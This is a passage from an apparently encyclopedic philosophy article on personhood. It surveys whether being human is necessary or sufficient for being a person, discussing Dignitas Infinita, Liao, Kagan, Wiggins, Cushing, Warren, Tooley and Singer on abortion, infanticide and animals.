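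The Vatican gives species a more prominent role. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith that Pope Francis approved, criticises people who prefer to speak of "personal dignity" instead of "human dignity". They take a person to be someone "capable of reasoning", and so they deny personal dignity to unborn children, dependent old people and people with mental disabilities. The Dicastery replies that the only prerequisite for dignity is "membership in the human species". It means what it calls ontological dignity, which people have simply because they exist and can never lose, unlike moral dignity, which they can lose by acting badly.

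The Dicastery worries that dignity would be insecure if it depended on a judgement about someone's ability to understand and act freely. But on the capacity view, someone's standing depends on having the capacity, not on being judged to have it. People do misjudge who can reason, but they have also misjudged who is fully human, as the history of slavery shows.

The Dicastery says that people have this dignity because God wills, creates and loves them, so being human shows that someone has it but is not why they have it. The Dicastery also says that reason alone can recognise the principle, but most of its explanation comes from the Bible and Christian doctrine.

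It isn't entirely clear that the declaration belongs in this section. The Dicastery reserves the concept of dignity for human beings, which sounds like the claim that only humans can be persons. But it does so while comparing human beings with other living creatures, and it relies on Boethius's definition of a person, which he meant to cover God and angels as well.

### Genes and lost possibilities

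Liao grounds rights in the genetic basis for moral agency, which he considers more tangible than a rational nature. As Grau (2010) explains in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, a being has this basis if the relevant genes are "activated and coordinating with each other in an appropriate way". Having it is sufficient for having rights, though Liao leaves open whether something else might be sufficient too. The being need not be a moral agent, have the potential to become one, or belong to a species whose normal members are moral agents. So an infant whose brain has failed to develop can qualify as long as the genes are there.

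But some disabilities are themselves genetic. Liao distinguishes damage to the genes for moral agency from damage that only stops moral agency from developing. In some disorders, a mutation leaves the body unable to process certain amino acids, which build up and poison the brain. A special diet started soon after birth often allows normal development, so Liao concludes that the genes for moral agency were intact. He admits that a human being could in theory lack these genes, and claims only that "virtually all human beings" have rights on this basis.

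Grau asks the reader to imagine a daughter, Betsy, whose genetic disorder means that she will never be a moral agent. Doctors say that the damage lies outside the crucial genes, so she has rights on Liao's account. Months later they discover that they mixed up the test results and that Betsy lacks one of the crucial genes. Her abilities and prospects haven't changed, but Liao's account no longer guarantees her rights. Grau thinks that whether she has rights can't depend on such a small genetic difference.

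Grau also argues that Liao's account gives rights to too many things. Liao considers a cabbage with the genes for moral agency and says that it may have rights if the genes are properly integrated, though it may then no longer be a cabbage. Grau imagines that this cabbage is later damaged so that it can never feel or think. It would still have the genetic basis for moral agency, as many anencephalic infants do, so on Liao's account it should take priority over a great ape that lacks that basis. Liao accepts that something "functionally similar" to the genes would also suffice, so Grau adds the example of a lawnmower with the right hardware and software, also damaged so that it can never be conscious.

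These examples are fanciful, but they raise a real problem. The genes seem valuable because of the moral agency they normally produce, and it is hard to see why they should matter in a being that will never have it. Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, maintains that Grau's objections do not undermine the account. But he concedes that the account covers only "virtually all" human beings, so it can't establish the sufficiency claim for every possible human being. He also doesn't want species itself to count, since he designed the account to avoid speciesism.

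Shelly Kagan, an American moral philosopher, looks instead at what human beings could have been. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog report of one of his lectures, Kagan says that nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. He concludes that most of us are "personists" rather than speciesists, meaning that we give persons a higher status whatever their species. He uses "person" in the descriptive sense.

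He must then explain why most people also give a severely disabled human being a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. He answers that the human being could have been a person if development had gone normally, while the animal could not. He calls such a human being a "modal person", using the philosophers' word for matters of possibility and necessity.

That is less than the sufficiency claim requires. In Kagan's terms, a modal person is not a person, and has only a somewhat higher status than a comparable animal. Some human beings might not even be modal persons. As McMahan reports, Kagan considers someone who was born without the genes for a brain that could support personhood, and who would have been a different individual with those genes. That human being could never have been a person, and Kagan's intuition is that their status would be no higher than a comparable animal's.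 But Kagan doubts that a small genetic change would have produced a different individual.

McMahan's main objection is that Kagan's view might give an anencephalic infant a higher status than a healthy one, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. Kagan's official definition covers only beings that could have been persons but no longer can be, so it excludes a healthy newborn, who can still become one. Kagan can reply that the healthy infant's greater abilities may outweigh this exclusion, and he says that he could widen the definition to include potential persons. But if being closer to personhood also raises a being's status, as he suggests, a late fetus might count for more than a severely disabled adult, which most people would also reject.

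The wider definition also includes dogs, or could one day. McMahan imagines inserting genes that make new tissue grow in a dog's brain, so that over several years the dog becomes a person while remaining the same dog. If that were possible, dogs could have the property that was supposed to set human beings apart.

This case is also awkward for Lee, because he counts an anencephalic infant as capable of reason partly on the grounds that surgeons might one day repair its brain. Lee would say that the infant's own constitution already disposes it to reason, whereas the dog would need something new. But McMahan thinks the difference between bringing out a potential and adding one is a matter of degree, and such an infant might need a great deal of help.

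Kagan says he wants to "go beyond the mere appeal to brute intuition" and explain why it matters that someone could have been a person. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* is a reply from a philosopher who doubts that Kagan can. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer discusses Kagan's related suggestion that someone's interests count for more if typical adults of their species are persons. Singer agrees that this would not be speciesism, but notes that defenders of natural law have long held such a view and that critics have written extensively about it.

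### A human life to lead

Grau concludes that Liao should give up the genetic substitute and say that human beings have rights because they are human. Diamond has tried to explain how being human could matter in this way. In an earlier paper, she described a human being as someone with a human life to lead, "someone whose fate is a human fate, as is mine". In *Response to McNaughton*, Diamond (2015) explains that she was using the familiar language of human connection, in which she hoped readers would feel at home. She was writing about how people express a sense of shared humanity, for example in literature.

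Chappell quotes Diamond as saying elsewhere that we can see people with severe cognitive disabilities as having a human fate as much as anyone else, even if we find that fate incomprehensible. Someone who is touched by such a person's response to music may be responding to a humanity they share. Diamond treats the response to music as helping the observer see a humanity that was already there, not as a capacity that qualifies someone as a person.

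Chappell makes a similar point with George Orwell's essay about a hanging. Orwell notices that the condemned man avoids a puddle on the way to the gallows, and that his fingernails are still growing. The growing fingernails remind the reader that he is a living human being, and for Chappell that is what has value. Nobody thinks that growing fingernails in themselves give a man a right to life.

Chappell uses an example from Nick Hornby's novel *A Long Way Down* to show what this means for someone who will never reason. Maureen's son Matty is so disabled that she does not know whether he gets anything even from colours. When he is eight, she has to redecorate the nursery he still sleeps in. She thinks white walls would be honest, but that by the same standard she should also stop talking to him and kissing him. "Everything I do is pretending," she says, "so why not pretend properly?" She chooses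 curtains with trains on them and begins buying the comics that a boy of his age might read.

Chappell admits that there is something delusional in this attitude. But it exaggerates an attitude that everyone needs from other people, since nobody fully lives up to the ideal of a person. Part of it is a kind of pity, the thought that this could have been us.

The Philosophical Salon essay *How do we define what is human and what is not?* defends the importance of "bare humanity" and extends the point beyond disability. It argues that understanding why it matters that someone is human also helps us to see other people justly and to resist other kinds of bias.

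Unlike Lee, Liao and Kagan, Diamond thinks being human matters in itself, and she can include Matty without guessing at hidden capacities or possible cures. Critics will say she has only described how we feel about one another. People have also felt a special bond with their own race, and that did not justify denying rights to others. Her defenders can reply that racists refuse to see that they share a human fate with their victims.

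Diamond has a harder time explaining why Matty has a claim on beings who are not human. A right to life holds against everyone, so a Martian would also do wrong to kill him, but a Martian could not think that Matty's fate is "a human fate, as is mine". Also, if Martians could be persons, a shared human life can't be what gives them their standing, so Diamond's account would need a separate explanation of why we must not kill them.

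## The view that only human beings are persons, but not all of them

This position gives up the claim that most people care about, that every human being is a person, and keeps the one with less support, that only human beings are. It is consistent, since "person" could apply only to some human beings, just as "puppy" applies only to some dogs. But few philosophers defend it outright, because the usual reason for denying that newborns are persons, that they can't yet reason or act responsibly, suggests that a Martian who could do both would be a person.

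The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu gives the plainest statement of this view in his reading of Akan thought. On his account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, being human is necessary but not sufficient for being a person. The Akan word *onipa* can mean either a member of the human species or a human being who has achieved the status of a person. People achieve this status to different degrees, whereas being human is neither an achievement nor a matter of degree. Wiredu cites Kenneth Kaunda, a former president of Zambia, who praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". According to the same entry, Kaunda meant that human beings achieve personhood and deserve more credit the more fully they achieve it. Sands (2024) adds that people achieve this status within and through a community, which makes it moral and political rather than biological.

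The kind of personhood Wiredu describes earns people esteem, not the right to life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Akan Philosophy of the Person* explains that nobody can fall below the level of a mere human being, who still has "certain minimum irreducible rights". An infant can therefore lack this personhood without losing any basic protection. People blame an able-bodied adult who fails to do their share, but they regard an infant as still preparing for personhood.

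The American ethicist Joseph Fletcher comes closer to denying some human beings a person's moral standing. Ware (2015), a critic, quotes him as writing that "mere biological life" has no personal status before minimal intelligence develops or after it is permanently lost. Fletcher says the same of an individual who has no self-control and whom medicine cannot help. Ware observes that Fletcher takes features of fully formed human life and requires a minimum level of each. But a nonhuman might also pass such a test, so it supports only the claim that some human beings are not persons, not the claim that all persons are human.

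The claim that only human beings are persons has a strong form, that nothing else could be a person, and a merely factual form, that nothing else we know of is one.

### Wiggins on persons and human beings

The British philosopher David Wiggins offers the most developed argument for tying persons to human beings, though he doesn't hold that some human beings are not persons. He writes mainly about what makes someone the same person over time, rather than who has a right to life. In a doctoral thesis, Ferner (2014) follows Wiggins's view through texts published between 1976 and 2012.

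Wiggins begins by objecting that Locke defined a person by a list of mental abilities, much as one might define a hoe by what it is for. Wiggins thinks we use the word "person" more as we use "rabbit". We learn what persons are by meeting them, and we keep discovering more about them, so any list of their characteristics is unfinished. In *Sameness and Substance* (1980) he proposed the "animal attribute view", which is roughly that a person is an animal of a kind whose typical members perceive, feel, remember, make plans, speak and so on, and think of themselves as doing so. He put dots in the definition to show that the list was incomplete.

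Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Sameness and Substance Renewed* describes this as an argument that it is a conceptual truth that persons are animals, aimed at philosophers who wanted to define persons entirely by function. Wiggins's definition excludes robots, and presumably angels, but no species of animal. He said that chimpanzees, dolphins or even a sufficiently amazing parrot might be persons, and that we could learn which kinds qualify only by investigating. Since the definition requires the abilities only of a kind's *typical* members, newborns and comatose patients qualify too. In 1980, then, Wiggins held that every human being is a person and that other animals could be.

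Wiggins later tied persons more closely to human beings, partly because he changed his mind about memory. Suppose someone once accidentally set fire to the Chigwell College of Commerce, and B seems to remember doing it. B really remembers it only if B was there, so the memory can't be what makes B the same person as the culprit. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler had made this objection to Locke. Wiggins resisted it in 1980 but accepted it in 2001, in *Sameness and Substance Renewed*. He concluded that we have to follow the life of a human being instead, and the book's final chapter bases its account on the human being.

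Wiggins's other argument draws on the American philosopher Donald Davidson. To interpret a stranger's speech, we have to assume that she reasons more or less as we do and believes what we would believe in her place. Wiggins adds that we need some idea of what would matter to her, which requires knowing something about human beings in general. He came to think of persons as beings whom we can interpret this way, in as much detail as we like, and who can interpret us. In 1996 he wrote that a human being is "our only usable paradigm" of such a being.

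He admitted that this doesn't prove that other animals can't be persons. But he challenged anyone who thinks they could be to describe, in detail, how we would make sense of nonhuman creatures and treat their feelings as if they were our own. He expected Martians, dolphins and automata to remain inscrutable. Ferner finds a stronger version of the argument in the paper *Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life*, where Wiggins suggests that people can agree about values only because they share a neurophysiology. That would exclude every natural kind with a different nervous system, whereas Wiggins's usual argument makes nonhuman persons hard to imagine but doesn't rule them out.

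Wiggins is stricter about artefacts, though not because people make them. He uses "artefact" for anything that lacks a natural way of living and developing that follows laws science could discover. A clock is an artefact because it is defined only by telling the time, whatever its mechanism. He left open whether people might one day synthesise a natural thing, so a human being assembled in a laboratory could be a person.

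The philosopher Paul Snowdon objected that having beliefs and desires is not obviously biological. Ferner suggests that Wiggins could point to sexual desire, which seems to require a particular kind of body, and argue that our other states of mind are too connected with it to be separated from it. But this shows at most that a being without such a body would lack some of our states of mind. People who believe in angels count them as persons without supposing that they feel sexual desire.

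The argument from interpretation has a larger gap. If we can't make sense of dolphins, the limitation may be ours, since dolphins might interpret one another well. Wiggins could reply that "person" is our word and we apply it to those we can understand. His argument would then be about our concept of a person and would not settle who has a right to life, since a Martian with plans and fears would not lose that right merely because human beings couldn't understand it.

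Ferner doubts that the concepts of person and human being are as closely connected as Wiggins thinks. He argues that our use of "person" has too mixed a history, including Christian doctrines of the soul and the Trinity, to reveal a single underlying idea. He also suggests that being a person may be only a phase in a human being's life. If persons also had to be human, which is more than Wiggins usually claims, then only some human beings, and nothing else, would be persons. Ferner instead concludes that a person might not have to be an organism at all. The example of puppies shows that this doesn't follow automatically. But anyone who rejects it has to explain why only human beings can enter the phase, and Wiggins's argument from interpretation doesn't establish that.

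Near the end of his 2001 book, Wiggins warned that, with large-scale organ transplantation, we would come to think of a human person as "something like an artefact", to be repaired and redesigned. Ferner reads this as a sign that Wiggins was no longer sure a person had to be a natural being. But Wiggins could equally have been warning about a way of thinking he still considered mistaken.

### The agency requirement

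The factual form doesn't depend on any theory of what "person" means. Elfstrom, in *Nonhuman Persons*, says that for much of Western history people were confident that no other creatures were persons, until an American legal group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, recently challenged the assumption. The best argument that only *some* human beings are persons has three premises:

1. Only moral agents, who can act on moral reasons and answer for what they do, are persons.
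2. As far as we know, only human beings are moral agents.
3. Some human beings, including newborns, are not moral agents.

Cushing argues against accepting the first premise and its consequence for newborns, a position he calls "agentism". Michael Francis Goodman defends a version of the requirement in his dissertation. He describes a sociopath who is self-conscious, rational and free but has no concept of right and wrong. Goodman concludes that the sociopath is not a moral person, because moral consciousness is both necessary and sufficient for being one. His requirement would exclude some articulate adults as well as babies.

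Bonnie Steinbock gives reasons for the second premise in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*. We hold human beings responsible for their actions, and they can help others simply because they recognise that someone's need is a reason to help. We can't persuade the rats in a house that they are treating us unjustly, so all we can do is try to get rid of them. But Steinbock allows that chimpanzees who have learned a language might be able to act on such reasons.

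Cushing uses the term "secondary speciesism" for treating species as a guide to who has the capacities that persons need. He doesn't think this is unjust in itself, and compares it to a film director interviewing only black men for the part of Malcolm X. But he thinks it is "rashly premature" to say that all nonhumans lack moral agency. A single chimpanzee with moral agency would refute the second premise, and agentists would then have to accept that being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person.

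The first premise is more doubtful still. Cushing distinguishes rights from duties and points out that agency is clearly necessary only for having duties. Most people think babies have rights without duties, so he puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. If Goodman's sociopath can't understand what is wrong with an action, perhaps we shouldn't blame him for it, but it doesn't follow that we may kill him.

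Agentists also have to accept unpleasant consequences. They can say that babies deserve some consideration because they can suffer, but laboratory animals can suffer too, and people experiment on them. Cushing notes that experiments on human beings who aren't agents would be even more useful than experiments on animals. His example is thalidomide, which he says harmed no animals in testing but had disastrous effects on human fetuses. Most people find such experiments appalling, and defenders of the agency requirement have looked for ways to rule them out.

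### Steinbock's special care

Steinbock doesn't say that some human beings aren't persons. She sets rights aside and asks who has a privileged position in the moral community, and she bases that position on capacities that some human beings lack. She therefore has to explain why we may experiment on a chimpanzee but not on a human being who is less able to reason.

The philosopher Kevin Donaghy was untroubled by such cases, because he thought it far worse to kill someone of normal intelligence than someone with less intellectual capacity than an adult pig. Steinbock replies that he should have compared killing the less intelligent human being with killing the pig. If intelligence justifies the privilege, killing the human being should be less serious, and she doubts that Donaghy believes this.

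She doubts that anyone will find a concrete, morally relevant difference to justify using the chimpanzee. She describes how we feel instead. Severely disabled people depend on us, while most animals manage without our help. We also think "That could be me" about disabled people, but it makes no sense to think that one might have been born a monkey. She concedes that her horror at experiments on disabled people may not be a moral emotion. But she says that it isn't wrong to give members of our own species special care out of sympathy, whereas a racist gives people less than he owes them.

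Cushing objects that if this care is more than we owe, we do nothing wrong when we stop giving it. We might even deserve praise for stopping, just as a white police officer who lets off nobody is more admirable than one who lets off only white speeders. So if we spare human beings who aren't agents from experiments only out of generosity, we could start experimenting on them without wronging them. Steinbock's comparison with racism also suits extra help better than harm, because favouring our own kind with gifts doesn't entitle us to injure others.

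A reviewer of Cushing's paper suggested that we might adopt the moral fiction that these human beings are agents. Courts once adopted the fiction that corporations were persons, which made a corporation's legal protections ordinary treatment rather than a favour. Cushing answers that we should keep asking whether a fiction is justified. He also doubts that anyone ever decided to pretend that babies were persons. He thinks people were probably fond of their own children and never examined the matter.

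### Personhood as a grant

A more ambitious revision drops the requirement that every person be an agent. On this view, agents are automatically persons, and they can grant personhood to others, such as babies and severely disabled people, as citizens by birth can naturalise foreigners. In Cushing's comparison, a foreigner whom the citizens turn away can't justifiably complain, because he never had an automatic claim to citizenship.

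Agents might admit only some human beings as persons. If they admitted all of them, this would no longer be a view on which some human beings are not persons. Cushing reports that Warren later defended a two-tiered view on which agents can admit a being only if it can feel and admitting it doesn't take rights away from those who are already persons. She thought that young children could qualify but fetuses could not, because a fetus's rights would conflict with the mother's right to control her own life.

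Cushing uses "tertiary speciesism" for the view that agents may favour their own species when they choose which nonpersons to admit. He objects that babies' standing would still depend on what the agents wanted. On this view, agents who refused to admit orphans and disabled people without families, and experimented on them instead, would violate nobody's rights.

To show what is wrong with favouring one's own species, Cushing imagines the agents meeting to decide whom to admit as persons. One finds children annoying and proposes to admit her cat Tibbles and similar cats, but no human infants. Another argues that medicine needs experimental subjects, and proposes to admit white infants but not all nonwhite infants. To spare parents' feelings, he would allow experiments only on nonwhite orphans, and in secret. He says there can be no objection, because none of the infants deserves to be a person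 anyway. Cushing thinks this reasoning is plainly unacceptable, and that favouring infants because they are human is no better.

The comparison with citizenship gives the defender a partial answer. A country that stripped naturalised citizens of their citizenship on a whim would wrong them, even though it had once been free to refuse them. Likewise, agents could wrong a child by taking away a status they had already granted. But this doesn't protect a child they refuse from the start.

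Cushing also considers the reply that all rights are social constructs, so babies' rights are no less secure than anyone else's. That reply would undermine the two-tiered view, which says that agents are persons whether or not anyone agrees. The claim that evolution has made us too loyal to our species to abandon its weakest members does not help either. Cushing notes that evolution may also lead one human group to see another as a competitor. Even if nobody would ever experiment on orphans, we would still want to know why doing so would be wrong.

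The best reply is that agents need good reasons for their choices, and that Steinbock's reasons apply to infants of every race. Her thought "That could be me" is risky to rely on, since a white agent might say he could no more have been born to black parents than to monkeys. Dependence is a better reason, because every human infant depends on others to survive. An agent who protects white infants because they are helpless has no good reason to deny other infants the same protection.

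This answers the racial parallel but raises two problems. Pets and many farm animals also depend on us, so the defender needs another reason to exclude them. And if an infant's helplessness *obliges* agents to protect its life, they wrong the infant by refusing. The infant then has a claim on them before they have granted it anything, so its moral standing doesn't come from them.

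## The view that being human is neither necessary nor sufficient

If a being's own mental capacities make it a person, its species is irrelevant. A Martian with the right capacities would be a person, and a human being without them would not. Mary Anne Warren, Michael Tooley and Peter Singer are the best-known defenders of this position. Their arguments differ, so an objection that works against one may not apply to the others.

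### Warren's five traits

Warren begins with a question that she says Noonan never considered: why identify the moral community with the set of human beings at all? She proposes that it consists of all and only people. To work out what people are, she imagines a space traveller who has to decide whether some unfamiliar beings are people or possible food. She then lists the traits she considers most central:

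1. consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
2. reasoning, which she explains as a "developed capacity to solve new and relatively complex problems"
3. self-motivated activity, relatively free of genetic or direct external control
4. the capacity to communicate messages on indefinitely many topics
5. self-awareness and a concept of oneself

She doesn't offer the list as a definition. She thinks the first two traits alone may well be enough to make a being a person, and that the first three quite probably are. She doesn't insist that any one trait is necessary, although she calls the first two fairly good candidates. To show that a fetus is not a person, she says she needs only the premise that a being with none of the five traits is certainly not one.

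She concludes that genetic humanity is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. She argues that it is not necessary because a nonhuman could have enough of the traits, so we should be ready to respect the rights of self-aware robots or intelligent beings from other worlds. Her argument that it is not sufficient relies on the minimal premise and the fact that some living human beings, such as patients who have permanently lost consciousness, have none of the traits.

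The premise is so modest that objections to particular traits do not refute it. Chappell argues that a creature with reason and self-consciousness but no sensations of pleasure or pain would undeniably be a person. That may be right, but it gives no reason to think that a being with none of the five traits is a person.

The premise also covers fewer human beings than Warren needs. She grants that a fetus of seven or eight months can apparently feel pain and may have a rudimentary form of consciousness. If so, it has the first trait to at least some degree, and the premise doesn't apply to it or to a newborn. For late fetuses, she argues instead that the more a being resembles a person in the relevant respects, the stronger its right to life, and that even a fully developed fetus is less like a person than the average fish is. She concludes that, on this basis, it has no more right to life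 than a newborn guppy. Her comparison may be reasonable for mental abilities, but it assumes that no other resemblance matters, which isn't obvious.

### Is the minimal premise obvious?

Warren thinks anyone who denied her premise would have "no notion at all" of what "person" means, and may be confusing personhood with genetic humanity. If opponents of abortion rejected her criteria, she says, the two sides would have irreconcilable concepts and could not settle their dispute objectively. She doesn't expect this, because she thinks nearly everyone shares the concept of a person.

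But Patrick Lee would reject the premise without confusing the two ideas, because he bases an embryo's rights on its rational nature and not on its species as such. Warren's second trait is a *developed* capacity, which Lee thinks a person can lack, so the premise only restates the disagreement with the kind view.

The argument also needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about rights. If "person" just means a being with some of these traits, hardly anyone will dispute the premise, but one could still ask why only persons have full moral rights. Warren answers that this is part of the concept of a person. If she is right, "person" is partly a moral word, and it is no longer obvious that a being without any of the five traits is not a person.

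Better support comes from cases in which the person seems to be gone while the human organism lives on. Tooley's later essay *Personhood* (1998) examines one such case, upper brain death, in which the parts of the brain that support thought have died but the rest can keep the body breathing. Many people believe the person no longer exists. If they are right, being a living human organism is not sufficient for being a person.

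The patient's case doesn't settle the question about embryos, because an embryo, unlike the patient, will probably think one day. Warren replies by imagining that alien scientists plan to break her space traveller's body into cells and turn them into several hundred thousand new people with his abilities and knowledge. She thinks he would be entitled to escape even if the aliens would hold him for only a day, and concludes that the rights of one actual person outweigh those of any number of potential people. But Lee, who thinks an embryo differs in kind from a sperm or an egg, can agree that the traveller may escape, because the traveller's cells are parts of him and none is yet an individual developing into a person.

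### From rights to a concept of oneself

In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) uses "person" to mean a being with a serious right to life, and argues that nothing can have that right unless it has a concept of itself.

1. Rights depend on desires. If you ask someone to destroy a thing you own, they don't violate your right by destroying it. So "A has a right to X" means roughly that, if A wants X, other people have an obligation not to deprive A of it, unless something more important outweighs that obligation. Tooley adds that A must be a subject of experiences and capable of wanting X. Otherwise a machine that searches for a socket to recharge its batteries might have rights.
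2. The right to life protects a subject of experiences, not an organism. Suppose that someone completely reprogrammed an adult's brain, replacing all the memories, beliefs and personality traits. No organism would have died, but Tooley thinks we would say that an individual had been destroyed.
3. It follows from the first two steps that a being has a right to life only if it can want to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
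4. To want something is to want a certain proposition to be true, and nobody can want that without understanding the proposition and having the concepts in it.
5. So a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time, and believes that it is such a self.

Tooley calls this the self-consciousness requirement. He says everyday observation makes it perfectly clear that a newborn baby doesn't meet it. He is inclined to think that meeting it is also sufficient for a right to life, though his case for infanticide doesn't depend on this. Species isn't part of the requirement, so an adult cat, dog or polar bear might meet it. Tooley finds this possibility far more disturbing than the question of when infanticide should become illegal. He says we may turn out to be "murdering innocent persons" in our everyday treatment of animals.

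The first step is the doubtful one. It matters whether the owner of a car wants it destroyed because people can waive many of their rights. That doesn't imply that someone who can't yet want a thing has no right to it. In a note, Tooley considers a child who inherits an estate but is too young to understand what an estate is. He says that the child has no right to it yet but will have one when mature, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. On this account, a guardian who gambles the estate away violates no right that the child has at the time.

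Bodily harm raises the same difficulty. A baby has no concept of a kidney, but a surgeon who painlessly removed one to sell it would seem to wrong the baby. Tooley could say that the surgeon wrongs the person the baby will become. That would explain why injuring a baby is so serious and, on his view, killing it is not, since a baby who is killed never becomes a person. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the account of rights, because it makes killing the baby less wrong than taking its kidney.

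### Tooley's kittens

In the first of his two arguments about kittens, Tooley observes that most people think it worse to kill an adult human being than to torture one for an hour. With a newborn kitten the order seems reversed, since he thinks killing it is not seriously wrong but torturing it for an hour would be heinous. The self-consciousness requirement explains the difference. A kitten can want a sensation to stop without having any idea of itself, so it can have a right not to be tortured. But without an idea of itself it can't want to continue existing, so it has no right to life.

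A simpler explanation also works. Perhaps a kitten has some claim to its life, but it loses less by dying than an adult human being does. The example would then show that lives differ in value, without showing which beings have a right to live.

The second argument is about potential. Tooley imagines a chemical that, if injected into a newborn kitten, would make it grow into a cat with all the psychological abilities of an adult human. Such cats would have a right to life once they could think and talk. But he thinks it wouldn't be seriously wrong to kill an ordinary newborn kitten instead of injecting it. Suppose that somebody injects a kitten by accident. According to what he calls the moral symmetry principle, stopping a process is no worse than declining to start it, provided the motives are the same, the effort is minimal and nothing else of moral significance results. So it isn't seriously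 wrong to kill the injected kitten before it has developed its new abilities. A human fetus has the same potential as that kitten, so its potential can't make killing it seriously wrong either.

Tooley defends the principle with the case of Jones, who wants Smith dead. Jones could shoot Smith, or he could gladly let a bomb kill him by not bothering to warn him, and Tooley finds no significant difference between the two. But Smith has a right to life in both versions, so the example doesn't show that refusing to create a being with such a right is no different from killing one that is already developing. Someone who thinks potential matters morally would say that the injected kitten is a victim, while the only victim when a kitten goes uninjected is the ordinary kitten that someone has killed.

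Still, the kitten is a problem for Lee. After the injection, its own body will develop the power to reason, much as an embryo's will. Lee must either accept the kitten as a person or explain why acquiring that potential through an injection is different from having it since conception.

### Singer on desires for the future

Singer's *Practical Ethics* (third edition, 2011) takes up Locke's idea of a person as a rational and self-aware being. Singer thinks that someone who gives preference to a life merely because it belongs to our species is in a position "uncomfortably similar" to a racist's. He traces the opposite view to Christianity. The Greeks and Romans left weak or deformed infants on hillsides to die, but Christians came to believe that everyone born of human parents was immortal and that killing a human being usurped a right of God, who owned us. He says this attitude to human life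 outlived the doctrines. This history may explain why people value every human life, but it can't replace the argument against that belief, because many beliefs with religious origins are true.

Singer then asks why it should be worse to kill a person than another conscious being. His answer is that a person knows she has a future and has desires about it, which killing her would thwart. A student may look forward to graduating, for example, or a child may want to go to a birthday party. Killing a snail thwarts no such desires, and Singer says the same is true of killing a newborn infant.

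Preference utilitarians can accept this reason because they judge actions by how far they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. Hedonistic utilitarians can't, because they count only pleasure and pain, and the dead don't feel frustrated. For them, killing persons is especially bad only because other persons hear about it and become afraid. Singer concedes that there is something odd about objecting to murder because of its effect on people other than the victim. Hedonistic utilitarians can still object that the victim has lost a happy future, but a happy animal that isn't a person also loses one when it is killed.

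In *Peter Singer on Euthanasia*, Pauer-Studer explains a preference as something a person chooses, after rational consideration, to promote her own interests. By that definition, babies and most animals would have no preferences. Singer's own account is broader, since he allows that a being with no idea of its future can want to escape pain.

Preferences can outweigh one another, so Singer's persons don't obviously have a *right* to life in Warren and Tooley's sense. In a review of the first edition, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire can't outweigh it too. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, an extract from the third edition, replies that creating a preference in order to satisfy it isn't good in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty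 of water. But if satisfying a new preference only makes up for having created it, then even a very happy life with a few unfulfilled wishes is slightly bad overall, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer calls this a serious objection.

In a National Humanities Center (2011) discussion of the extract, Singer said he had changed his mind on one point since the second edition. He now thought that the ability to anticipate the future varies by degrees, with no sharp cut-off. On this view, painlessly killing an animal that has some foresight would be wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future. This fits what we know about animals better than a sharp cut-off does. But human beings also differ in how far ahead they look, so Singer would need a further principle to avoid saying that killing an impulsive adult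 is less wrong than killing a prudent one.

### Cushing's dilemma

Cushing reaches a similar position with a different argument. He rejects every version he can find of the view that all and only human beings are persons, and says there is no middle ground between two options. One is to hold that moral agency is necessary for being a person, and accept that many human beings are not persons. The other is to deny this and adopt a looser standard that includes babies, and accept that many persons are not human. Cushing chooses the second and concludes that the law should ban a vast number of the ways we now use animals.

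He is inclined to think that something like sentience, the capacity to feel, is closest to a defensible standard, and he credits the idea to Singer. But Singer uses sentience to decide whose interests count, not whose death is as serious as a person's. Singer gives a mouse's pain the same weight as a similar human pain without calling the mouse a person.

Being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person on either option, though the class of persons is small if agency is required and enormous if sentience is enough. If agency is required, babies are human but not persons, so being human is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, since E.T. is an agent but not human, and Cushing has already argued that killing him would be murder. If sentience is enough, many animals are persons, so being human is not necessary. Babies are then persons too, but if sentience is also required,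 early embryos and permanently unconscious patients are not, so being human is still not sufficient.

The dilemma doesn't cover every view, though. Cushing assumes for simplicity that a being either has all the basic rights of a person or isn't one. He admits that someone could challenge this, and Singer's differences of degree conflict with it. The kind view also avoids the dilemma. Its defenders don't require agency, so they count babies as persons without counting every creature that can feel.

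### Sleep and anaesthesia

A patient under general anaesthetic isn't reasoning, communicating or thinking about the future. Chappell reports a common complaint that a theory must be flawed if it makes it an open question whether such a patient is a person.

Tooley saw that on his first account of rights, someone who steals your car while you sleep does nothing wrong, because you don't want anything at the time. He therefore allows that people can violate your right to something you would want now if you were not temporarily unconscious. He makes the same exception for people who are emotionally unbalanced and people whose desires come from conditioning. So a psychiatrist may not kill a patient who asks to die during a passing depression, and nobody may enslave a man who has been conditioned to want slavery.

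The exceptions don't cover newborns, because Tooley still requires the ability to form the relevant desire. A sleeping adult still has the concept of a continuing self, which a newborn lacks even when awake. Singer treats sleep in much the same way, pointing out that a self-aware being has desires that extend beyond periods of unconsciousness, such as wanting to finish a degree or have children. An animal with no such desires expects nothing when it falls asleep and isn't aware on waking that it existed before.

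This is a good answer for ordinary sleep and anaesthesia, but it is less convincing for the coma Lee imagined, because that patient may have lost the concept of a self along with all other memories and skills. Tooley's example of the reprogrammed brain suggests he would say that the original individual no longer exists, and that the patient will become a person again, or become a new person. Most people would still think it terrible to kill the patient.

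Tooley later loosened the requirement so that, according to *Philosophical aspects of the abortion debate*, a being need only possess the concept of a continuing self "at some time". That would include Lee's patient, who had the concept before the illness. Taken literally, it would also include a newborn who will acquire the concept in a year or two. But *Persons* reports that in 1983 Tooley still denied that newborns are persons. To exclude them, he has to say either that only past possession of the concept counts or that the baby and the older child are not the same subject of experiences.

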